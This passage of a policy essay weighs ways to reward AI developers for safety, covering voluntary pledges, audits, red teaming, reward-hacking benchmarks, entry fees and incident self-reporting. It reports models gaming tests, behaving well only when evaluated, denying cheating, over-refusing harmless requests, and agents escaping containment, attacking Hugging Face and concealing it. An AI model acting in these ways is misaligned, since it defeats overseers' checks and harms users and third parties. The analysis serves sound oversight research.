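This advice is less reassuring when applied to AI. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so even a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If disasters also hurt the public, recklessness would be harmless in a narrower range of cases, and there would be less danger of punishing it too much. The rewards also speed up developers, which a sponsor worried about the race might not want. Developers in the model can see whether their rivals were safe in the last round, but a sponsor often cannot.

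### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten policy without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

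Nobody had paid Anthropic for the pledge, and no contract prevented the company from changing it. The main penalty for changing it was damage to the company's reputation. The earlier rough estimate, based on Gan's model and Anthropic's later market value, put the cost of a month's delay at more than $30 billion. If that is even roughly right, concern for its reputation could hardly have held the company to a long pause.

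In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly instead of secretly breaking it, and a pause by one company might only have let a less careful rival take the lead. But a sponsor should not pay much for a promise that the developer can rewrite. The sponsor could ask for a fixed-term contract, or one that requires the developer to give a year's notice of any change and return part of the money.

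### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it says each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

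Since then, the government has added deadlines but no legal obligation. The task force Trump set up to oversee AI held its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or "inadequate corrective action". The leaders also planned a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

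The task force met the companies again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, also reported the deadline for hiring auditors. Semafor still called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

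The deadline raises p in the honest-work condition, because everyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. But it leaves F at zero, because a company that hasn't will owe nothing, although it may annoy a government that buys its products and could support stricter laws. A company that falsely claims to have complied takes a greater risk, because it may break existing laws against deceiving customers or investors. Those laws give companies a reason to tell the truth about what they are doing, but they do not stop a company from openly changing its mind.

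Hiring an auditor does not guarantee a good audit, since the accord does not say what auditors must test or who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about what she considers a giant loophole in the accord, asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both articles come from people whose firms sell audits and would probably gain from stricter standards. The worry is still reasonable, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has reason to prefer a cheap and lenient one.

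### Why voluntary terms may still be worth having

The best argument for the accord is speed, since the auditor deadline falls 93 days after the signing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, none of which Congress has passed. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. California's plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies were also still proposals when the paper reported them in November.

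Voluntary terms are also easier to revise. National Law Review points out that detailed rules could quickly become obsolete as the technology changes. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

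Weak terms can also attract more signatories, because a developer risks little by joining. Suppose six developers sign a voluntary promise to hire auditors and half keep it, while only two would have signed a binding contract. The voluntary promise leads to three audits instead of two. But the three developers that keep it probably have the least to hide, and the sponsor may care most about the others. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, even though its terms are easy.

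This advantage disappears when the alternative is a law, which applies to developers whether or not they agree to it. The accord allows for this change. Its text, published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Some developers also want legislation. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out what a law should include and described steps the company has already taken voluntarily.

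Even without a law, a sponsor could offer to pay for a developer's audit under a binding contract that let the sponsor choose the auditor and receive the full report. A developer that had already promised to hire an auditor would have little reason to refuse, unless it wanted to control what the auditor found.

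## Checking that the research made systems safer

Whoever chooses the auditor, it can check the research by reading the developer's published method, asking another team to repeat the experiment, or measuring whether a model behaves better than it did before. But a developer can pass any of these checks without making its systems much safer.

### Papers, replications and test scores

A published method is the easiest result to check, but it is the weakest evidence that systems became safer. The developer may report only the one experiment in ten that worked, or test the method only on a small model. A sponsor could require developers to register their experiments in advance and publish all the results, but reviewers would still have to trust the developer's results on models they cannot use.

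Replication helps if the second team has no stake in the result. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. But rivals are not ideal judges. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic admitted its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that used external tools. Companies that expect to test each other again may also be lenient.

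The sponsor comes closest to buying what it wants when it tests the model before and after the work and pays for the measured change. But the developer can start from an unusually bad version, train the model on questions like those in the test, or submit a version that users never get.

Testers can also change the system. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes tests in which British government researchers gave models internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking. Such tests are a sensible way to learn what a model might do, but they do not measure the product customers use. A contract therefore has to state which version of the system will be judged and which safeguards will be on.

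### Effort that nobody measures

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to steer the economy. A low failure rate on a test may be a fair sign of a safe model while developers are working on safety in general. Once a sponsor pays for the low rate, developers will look for the cheapest way to get it.

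In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, higher pay for a measured task draws effort away from the others. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage. The usual example is a bonus for test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

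Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers. It assigns *a* of them to lower a measured failure rate and *b* of them to look for failures that nobody has listed yet. The developer's own benefit is √a + √b, so it splits the team five and five. A bonus that doubles its benefit from the measured work changes the total to 2√a + √b, so the developer assigns eight people to the measured failure and two to the search. If each kind of work is useful only alongside the other, so that the public's benefit is a × b, that benefit falls from 25 to 16. The bonus then leaves the public better off only if the developer also expands the team to at least 13. If the two kinds of work instead help independently, so that the public's benefit is also √a + √b, it falls by only about 5%.

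Developers may make a system less useful to get a better safety score. The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's models avoided false statements by refusing to answer up to 70% of the time.

*FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, measured this trade-off with 1,010 dangerous requests, each paired with a harmless version. On scales from 0 to 100, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14 but the highest score for refusing harmless requests, 22. DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a harmless request, but its risk score was 78. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 22 and a refusal score of 5, so a model can do fairly well on both. These models are now old, but a sponsor could still set a limit for each score. A newer safety index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also tests harmful and legitimate requests together, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA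 and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

### ZEW's two measures

ZEW's plan would measure a model's safety by red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave, and its usefulness by public comparisons between unnamed models.

In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter propose that an independent organiser recruit red teamers and give them access to the model. Red teamers would earn more for finding failures that are harmful or new, which would discourage them from all trying the same trick. Separate validators would decide whether an output is unwanted and how serious it is, because developers' own red teamers have often judged their own results. The developer would pay for everything, so it would have a reason to fix what failures it can before the red teaming starts.

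Nobody can try every possible input, so Rehse and colleagues would measure how much money or skill it takes to make the model misbehave. This is a good choice because a failure rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attackers get. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) reports a success rate of about 50% when attackers get ten attempts at slipping malicious instructions past a model's safeguards. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A developer could therefore describe the same model as 93% secure or 50% secure. A milestone needs to specify the number of attempts, the attackers' skill and budget, and the time they have. The chief executive of the testing company EquiStamp said in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that outside evaluators once had about five weeks to test a model before release and now sometimes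 get five days.

Rehse, Valet and Walter recommend measuring usefulness with something like Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They call it difficult to game, but events within months weakened that claim. In April 2025, Meta reached second place with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. Singh, Nan and colleagues then reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. Even if 27 versions are equally good, their scores will differ by chance. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score will typically be about 20 points above the average.

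A sponsor could prevent both tricks by publishing every score and accepting only the version the developer releases. It should also avoid using a model's rank as the milestone, because a model drops in the ranking when rivals improve. In ZEW's plan, inflated usefulness scores matter less than inflated safety scores, since the comparison only has to exclude models that are safe because they do very little.

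### Models that recognise a test

A deeper problem with red teaming is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that, given one record of a test and one of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later models may well be better at this.

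If models can recognise tests, worthless safety research could look successful. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate is 2%. If further training raises its recognition of tests to 90%, the measured rate falls to 1%. The developer could then claim, perhaps sincerely, to have halved the failures, even though the model would still misbehave in 10% of real tasks.

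Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* shows how much a test's result can depend on its design. The researchers trained a large model on 80 tasks in which they knew it could cheat. In later simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. But it appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader, or no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. A sponsor that tested the model only under those conditions would not have seen that the model it paid for was dangerous.

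Testers cannot always tell what a model has inferred about its situation. Axios reports that after the British tests, the researchers were unsure how far one agent had mistaken its real actions for part of a fictional scenario. Asking the model is little help. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that models exploited bugs in its scoring code but disavowed cheating when asked about it.

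A sponsor could instead look at failures in ordinary use, where there is no test for the system to recognise. But the developer keeps the records of those failures, so the sponsor would need to make access to them a condition of payment. The approach also works only if enough users have encountered the failure, so it is unsuitable for rare disasters.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates as a milestone

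The behaviour METR found, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, is called reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing independent measurements of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and did not report it.

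| Model | Share of scenarios with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This has some features of a good milestone. An outside company does the measuring, the numbers are easy to compare, and the gap between the best and worst models is large. The problem is also hard to fix superficially. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a non-profit that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, describes a model that cheated 80% of the time, and 95% of the time when the instructions asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

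If a sponsor offered $100 million to each developer whose model scored below 5%, OpenAI and Anthropic could collect immediately for models they had already built. Anthropic's rate had already fallen from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, so some of this progress happens without a prize. If the sponsor paid for improvement instead, xAI and Google could earn the most because some of their models had done so badly. The fairest compromise may be a threshold that no current model meets, but GPT-6.2 Astra's score is already so low that there is very little room to set one below it.

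Chance would also decide some payments. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a conventional 95% interval, a model with a true rate of 6% and a similar margin of error would score below 5% about 28% of the time. With three independent attempts, it would have about a 63% chance of scoring below 5% at least once and winning. Chance could also decide the auction that rewards the safer of two models whenever their true rates were close. Testing more scenarios would narrow the range, but somebody has to write and check them.

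Gray Swan publishes its full data, which lets outsiders check the results but would also let developers train on the scenarios once money was at stake. The sponsor would need a new set of hidden scenarios for each round and a reliable way to decide what counts as cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Developers would dispute the ambiguous cases if $100 million were at stake.

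Other dangers could get worse while developers worked on this rate. Gray Swan's tracker has 17 benchmarks, and different models lead on different ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* ranks two Gemini 4 models first at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against those two models, and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. A sponsor could announce that it will draw one benchmark at random after developers submit their models and pay according to that score. Developers would then have to work on all 17, but they could still neglect dangers that none of the benchmarks covers.

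Gray Swan told reporters that it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to developers. A prize would make those private tests far more valuable to a developer that wanted to practice, so a sponsor should not let the same company both sell practice tests and judge the result.

### Entry fees that discourage bluffing

Even with an imperfect test, a sponsor can discourage developers from submitting models they believe are unsafe. Bates, Jordan and colleagues worked out how a regulator can do this for medicines in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022). A drug company knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works, and it pays for the trial. If approval is valuable enough and trials are cheap, the company will test drugs it expects to fail, because some will pass by luck. The regulator can stop this by making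 sure a company can't expect a useless drug to earn back the cost of its trial.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* extends this to AI models that a regulator can test but not inspect. A developer pays a fee to enter the market, and the test results determine how much it may then earn. For this to work, a developer must expect to earn more than the fee if its model is safe, and no more than the fee if it is unsafe.

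Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test 5% of the time, and a developer receives $100 million if its model passes. Entering an unsafe model is then worth $5 million on average before any entry fee. If the fee is $3 million, a developer with an unsafe model gains $2 million on average and will enter. At $5 million it breaks even, and above that it loses money. If safe models pass 80% of the time, a developer with one still makes $75 million on average after paying a $5 million fee. Unlike a fine for faked work, the fee does not require proof that anyone cheated.

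Developers are rarely certain whether their models are safe. If a developer puts the chance at q, its expected reward in millions of dollars is

100 × [0.8q + 0.05(1 − q)] = 5 + 75q

A fee of $5 million therefore keeps out only developers that are sure their models are unsafe. The sponsor has to charge $42.5 million to keep out those that see less than a 50% chance that their models are safe. Paying that fee is good evidence that a developer sees at least a 50% chance, because it would otherwise lose money on average.

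A high fee also discourages research. Suppose a safety project costs $40 million and has a 60% chance of producing a safe model, and the developer will learn whether it succeeded. With a $5 million fee, the developer expects to earn 60% of $75 million, or $45 million, so the project is worth starting. With a $42.5 million fee, it expects only $22.5 million and will not start. The sponsor would have to raise the reward too, and a small firm might still be unable to afford the fee.

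The calculation's most important assumption is that the sponsor knows how often unsafe models pass. If the real rate is 15%, a bluff is worth $15 million, which leaves $10 million of profit after the $5 million fee. An unsafe model that can detect that it is being tested may pass far more often than that, and the sponsor might find out only afterwards.

The fee also depends on the number of attempts. If one fee covers three independent attempts, an unsafe model passes at least once 14% of the time, so the fee has to be $14.3 million. Charging $5 million per attempt also works, unless the developer can rehearse privately on similar questions and submit only the version that happens to score best.

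Passing may also be worth more to a developer than the prize money. In the earlier estimate, a respected safety prize could add $130 million to Anthropic's market value. A successful bluff would then be worth $230 million, and the fee would have to be $11.5 million to deter bluffing.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proves another limit that affects ZEW's two measures. A suitable set of fees and rewards exists only if mixing two unacceptable models always gives another unacceptable model. (The set of unacceptable test results must also include its boundary.) Suppose a milestone requires average scores of at least 65 for both safety and usefulness. One model scores 95 for safety and 40 for usefulness, and another scores 40 for safety and 95 for usefulness, so both fail. But a developer that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, will average 67.5 on both measures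 and pass, even though every request goes to a model that failed.

If the sponsor tightens the rule to exclude the mixture, it must also reject an honest developer whose single model scores 67.5 on both, because the two look the same from outside. A single combined score would avoid this problem, but it would let high usefulness make up for poor safety. It would be better for the sponsor to inspect the system and count its models, which a paid developer could agree to in its contract.

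### Paying the evaluators

All of this assumes that the evaluators do their job well. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study how a government should pay private evaluators that AI companies are required to use. They extend the race model that Han and colleagues used to compare rewards with sanctions. In both models, reckless companies move faster but risk disaster.

Each evaluator first decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, a careful evaluator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a careless one never does. Companies see this choice before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when the evaluator is careful. A company that gets caught has to slow down. Evaluators and companies then gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

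The government can pay evaluators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or it can pay every evaluator and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the second approach a vigilant incentive. The table shows their example in dollars if good testing costs an extra $1 million and the government pays $1.2 million.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful evaluator | Bounty: careless evaluator | Vigilant pay: careful evaluator | Vigilant pay: careless evaluator |
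|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −$1 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Always unsafe | −$0.28 million | $0 | −$0.57 million | $0 |
| Safe only if the evaluator is careful | −$1 million | $0 | $0.2 million | $0 |

Bounties fail because good testing scares companies into behaving safely, which leaves the careful evaluator with nobody to catch. It stops investing, and companies go back to being reckless. With vigilant pay, the evaluator earns money for keeping companies safe. Let g be the payment, d the extra cost of careful testing, and p the chance that a careless evaluator catches an unsafe company. When companies adjust to the evaluator, careful testing pays if

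g > d / (1 − p²)

Here p is zero, so any payment above $1 million is enough.

In the simulations, bounties had almost no effect on safety, while vigilant pay led many evaluators to invest and made companies safer. It did not work completely, because careless evaluators earn more than careful ones when companies are always safe, so evaluators can become less careful. Careful evaluators also lose money if companies are always unsafe, unless the payment is above about $2.8 million. A payment that large would keep evaluators strict even when the risks were low, which Bova and colleagues consider a drawback unless an accident would do great harm to outsiders.

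These results come from a model with 50 evaluators and 50 companies, far more than exist at the frontier of AI. The model also assumes that the government always discovers what an evaluator missed. If it discovers only one miss in ten, a careless evaluator keeps its pay 90% of the time, and the payment has to exceed $10 million before spending $1 million on testing is worthwhile. For rare disasters, the government may not discover a miss until the disaster happens, when the evaluator may have spent the money or closed down.

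ZEW's red teamers would face a similar problem. They earn money only when they find failures, so the best ones would have less reason to stay as models became safer. A sponsor could also pay them a basic fee and check their work by planting flaws in some of the models they test, much as Jane Street hid a trigger in a model for its competition. Red teamers that missed too many would lose part of the fee. The share of planted flaws they missed would give the sponsor a direct estimate of how often they miss failures, although planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

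## Rewarding developers for disclosing failures

Evaluators can find only the failures that their tests reach. A developer also learns of failures from its own experiments, staff and users, and a sponsor would want to know about those too. In self-reporting, a developer discloses a failure to an authority or the public. Paying a developer to do this is harder than paying it to release finished research it has kept private, because admitting a failure can bring fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

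### Why silence does not prove bad news

In theory, developers might disclose their failures without any reward. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explain why a seller may be unable to hide bad news by keeping quiet.

Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and customers pay more for models they believe are safer. If nobody published, customers would assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect the silent developers to average 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues until every developer except one with the worst possible score gains by publishing.

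The argument assumes that publishing is free, that nobody can publish a false score, and that customers know every developer has a score. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the last assumption. If some developers never ran the test, those with bad results can stay silent, and customers cannot tell the two groups apart.

The example shows how many can hide. Let p be the chance that a developer has run the test, and let t be the score below which it keeps quiet, written as a fraction of 100. A developer exactly at t gains nothing either way, so t must equal the score that customers expect from a silent developer. This gives

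pt² + 2(1 − p)t = 1 − p

If half of developers have run the test, t is 0.41, so a developer that knows its score is below 41 hides it. The threshold falls to 24 if 90% have run the test, and it is still 9 if 99% have. A sponsor can therefore get more disclosure just by establishing who has run which tests. It could pay developers to run a named test and have an auditor confirm that they did. Customers would then have good reason to be suspicious of a developer that did not publish its score.

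Customers also have to treat a developer's silence as a sign of poor results. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which people were not suspicious enough of silence, so those with poor results gained by withholding them.

The AI incidents of 2026 were hard for outsiders to interpret for the reason Dye gave. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents when they escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* puts the number of agents at nearly 700 and adds that they tried to hide what they had done. According to Just Security, the models included a prototype that OpenAI intended only for internal use. They exploited previously unreported software flaws to complete a narrow test, despite OpenAI's containment measures.

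Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If that is right, OpenAI had nothing to disclose in the four days between, but nobody outside the company could have known that. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies later disclosed other breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Those delays could reflect ignorance, slow investigations or concealment.

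### What makes a developer report, and what makes it look

Kaplow and Shavell made the standard case for lighter penalties for those who report themselves in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a developer knows of a failure that someone else has a 20% chance of discovering anyway, and discovery would cost the developer $50 million in fines, damages and lost business. Concealing the failure then costs $10 million on average, so the developer will report it only if reporting costs no more than that.

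If an authority makes reporting a failure cost the developer slightly less than $10 million, the developer will report it and the authority won't have to investigate. The developer still has almost as much reason to prevent failures, because it expects each one to cost about $10 million. Kaplow and Shavell's result is theoretical, and they assume that wrongdoers know what they have done.

A developer often doesn't know how its systems fail, and it can choose not to find out. Courts and regulators tend to treat a company that missed a problem more gently than one that hid it. If a failure the developer never knew about would cost it $30 million when discovered, and the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected cost is $6 million. A developer that has to pay $8 million to report the failure would therefore rather never have found it.

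Suppose there is an even chance that a model has such a failure, and a $1 million search would reveal it. Without a search, the developer expects to lose half of $6 million, or $3 million. With one, it pays $1 million and has an even chance of having to report. If reporting costs L million dollars, the developer searches only if

1 + L/2 ≤ 3

so reporting can cost at most $4 million. If it costs between $4 million and $10 million, the developer reports failures that it stumbles on but does not go looking for them. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) analysed the same problem for polluters in *Environmental Self-Auditing*. A company that audits itself may only be collecting evidence for its own punishment.

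The table shows how various changes affect the most that reporting can cost before the developer stops reporting or searching.

| Change | Reports a known failure | Searches for failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $4 million |
| Discovery of a concealed failure costs $100 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Discovery of an unknown failure costs $50 million | $10 million | $8 million |
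| The sponsor pays for the search | $10 million | $6 million |
| The sponsor pays $3 million for each failure reported | $13 million | $7 million |
| The chance of discovery doubles to 40% | $20 million | $10 million |

Punishing concealment more harshly does not encourage developers to search for failures, because a developer that would report whatever it found never expects to be punished for concealment. Punishing ignorance more harshly does encourage searching, but the authority then has to show that the developer should have looked. Raising the chance that undisclosed failures are discovered both encourages searching and discourages concealment.

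The example leaves out the ordinary benefit of finding a failure, which is that the developer can fix it before losing customers. If this benefit were worth $3 million, the developer would search even when reporting cost $7 million. The benefit is smaller for rare failures that mostly hurt other people, so developers need more encouragement to look for those.

An authority also controls only part of the cost of reporting, because it can waive a fine but cannot control how investors react. If a disclosure lowered Anthropic's market value by 0.01%, shareholders would lose about $130 million, more than any penalty in the table. The largest developers may therefore care more about confidentiality than about fines. But a confidential report doesn't warn customers, and it helps other developers only if the authority passes on the lesson.

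### When leniency makes developers careless

Too much leniency can also make developers careless. Suppose the developer in the example could have prevented the failure for $2 million. When reporting costs $4 million, the developer takes this precaution, because skipping it would mean an expected loss of $3 million whether or not it searches. If the authority makes reporting free, the developer can skip the precaution, spend $1 million on a search and report whatever it finds, which costs $1 million less than the precaution.

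The authority has to keep the cost of reporting between $2 million and $4 million to get both the precaution and the search. A developer that skips precautions might do little damage if it searches before releasing the model, but it could do a great deal if the failure harms other people first. The authority would also have to guess the range, because the developer knows much more about the costs of precautions and searches.

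Paying developers for each failure they report also lets them profit from having failures if the payment exceeds the cost of reporting. A sponsor can limit this problem by paying developers to search for failures instead, or by paying only for failures in models they released before the scheme began. Lenient terms can also exclude recklessness and repeated failures, and leave victims free to claim compensation.

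Evidence from price-fixing cartels suggests that leniency need not encourage misconduct. In 1993, the US government strengthened its offer of amnesty to the first cartel member to confess. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose at first and then fell below its earlier level, as it would if the policy exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones. But cartel members have to worry that a partner will confess first. A developer hiding a failure in its own model has no such partner, although its employees might report it.

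Relief that applies whether or not a company reports would be worse than none. If a law cut the cost of being caught concealing a failure from $50 million to $20 million, the developer in the example would report a known failure only if reporting cost at most $4 million, down from $10 million. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, a post by an American privacy organisation, objects to a Senate proposal to limit major technology companies' liability and states' power to act against them. That objection would be strongest if companies could get the relief without disclosing anything.

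### How American aviation collects mistakes

The best-known precedent for leniency toward people who report failures comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

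The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with the FAA's money. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

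The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence for breaking a rule if the pilot meets all of these terms:

- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

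If the FAA learns about the violation from another source, it may still record it, but it does not penalize the pilot. FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports themselves for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

The system has collected more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year in the years before the COVID-19 pandemic. A pilot gives up very little by reporting, but may risk a licence by staying silent. The terms also guard against carelessness by denying protection to people who break rules on purpose.

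The reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because people choose whether to send them, several may describe the same event, and NASA does not verify most of them. A sudden increase might mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that more pilots know about the scheme.

AI would also be harder to cover with a confidential reporting system like NASA's, because so few companies build the most capable models. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a report of a huge training run that went wrong could have come from only a handful of developers. AI developers may also have less personal reason to report, since they may be protecting strangers, while a pilot who reports a dangerous approach path may be protecting their own life.

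A separate FAA programme for airlines is closer to what an AI sponsor would need. An airline can avoid a fine by disclosing a violation before the FAA discovers it, if it stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for more than a week. The FAA sought a fine of $10.2 million in 2008 and settled for $7.5 million a year later. An FAA supervisor had let the flights continue, which suggests that a cooperative scheme can make both the regulator and the company careless.

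### What developers had to report by December 2026

American law does not generally require developers to report dangerous model behaviour. In a September 2026 explainer, CNA notes that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in a test unless the behaviour affects data, investors or consumers, or triggers an industry-specific rule.

| Rules | What a company must report | What can go unreported |
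|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, within four business days of deciding that they do | Most behaviour in tests, and incidents at companies that have not sold shares to the public |
| Data-breach laws in all 50 US states | Exposure of certain personal information | Failures that expose none |
| California's frontier AI law | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe | Serious breaches that physically hurt nobody |
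| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Near misses, and lessons that would help other developers |

Anthropic came under the securities rules when it sold shares to the public, but those rules define a cybersecurity incident as something that endangers a company's own systems or data, so an attack by its model on someone else may not count. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead people about safety, which gives developers a reason not to lie about a failure but doesn't necessarily encourage them to disclose it.

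California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state law's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Hundreds of agents had broken into another company, but they had not physically injured anybody. Even above the threshold, the law's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would give a large developer little reason to report something embarrassing.

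OpenAI notified the EU about the attack. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, or that developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. It argues that reporting rules are failing, since the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and developers' own announcements rather than through the reporting rules. This is reasonable evidence of a gap, although nobody can know how many incidents remain hidden.

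Several of GovAI's seven recommendations would change the calculation in the earlier example. It proposes testing safe harbours, which protect companies that report candidly and early, so developers would lose less by reporting. Better ways of tracing an agent's actions to its developer, and rules about which records developers must keep, would make failures more likely to be discovered. GovAI would also make developers plan how to fix each failure and have someone check that they did, which should reduce the risk that leniency encourages carelessness.

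The other recommendations would widen the duty to report to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and would require independent investigations of the most serious cases. Britain is moving slowly in a similar direction. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the government announced on 12 October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses.

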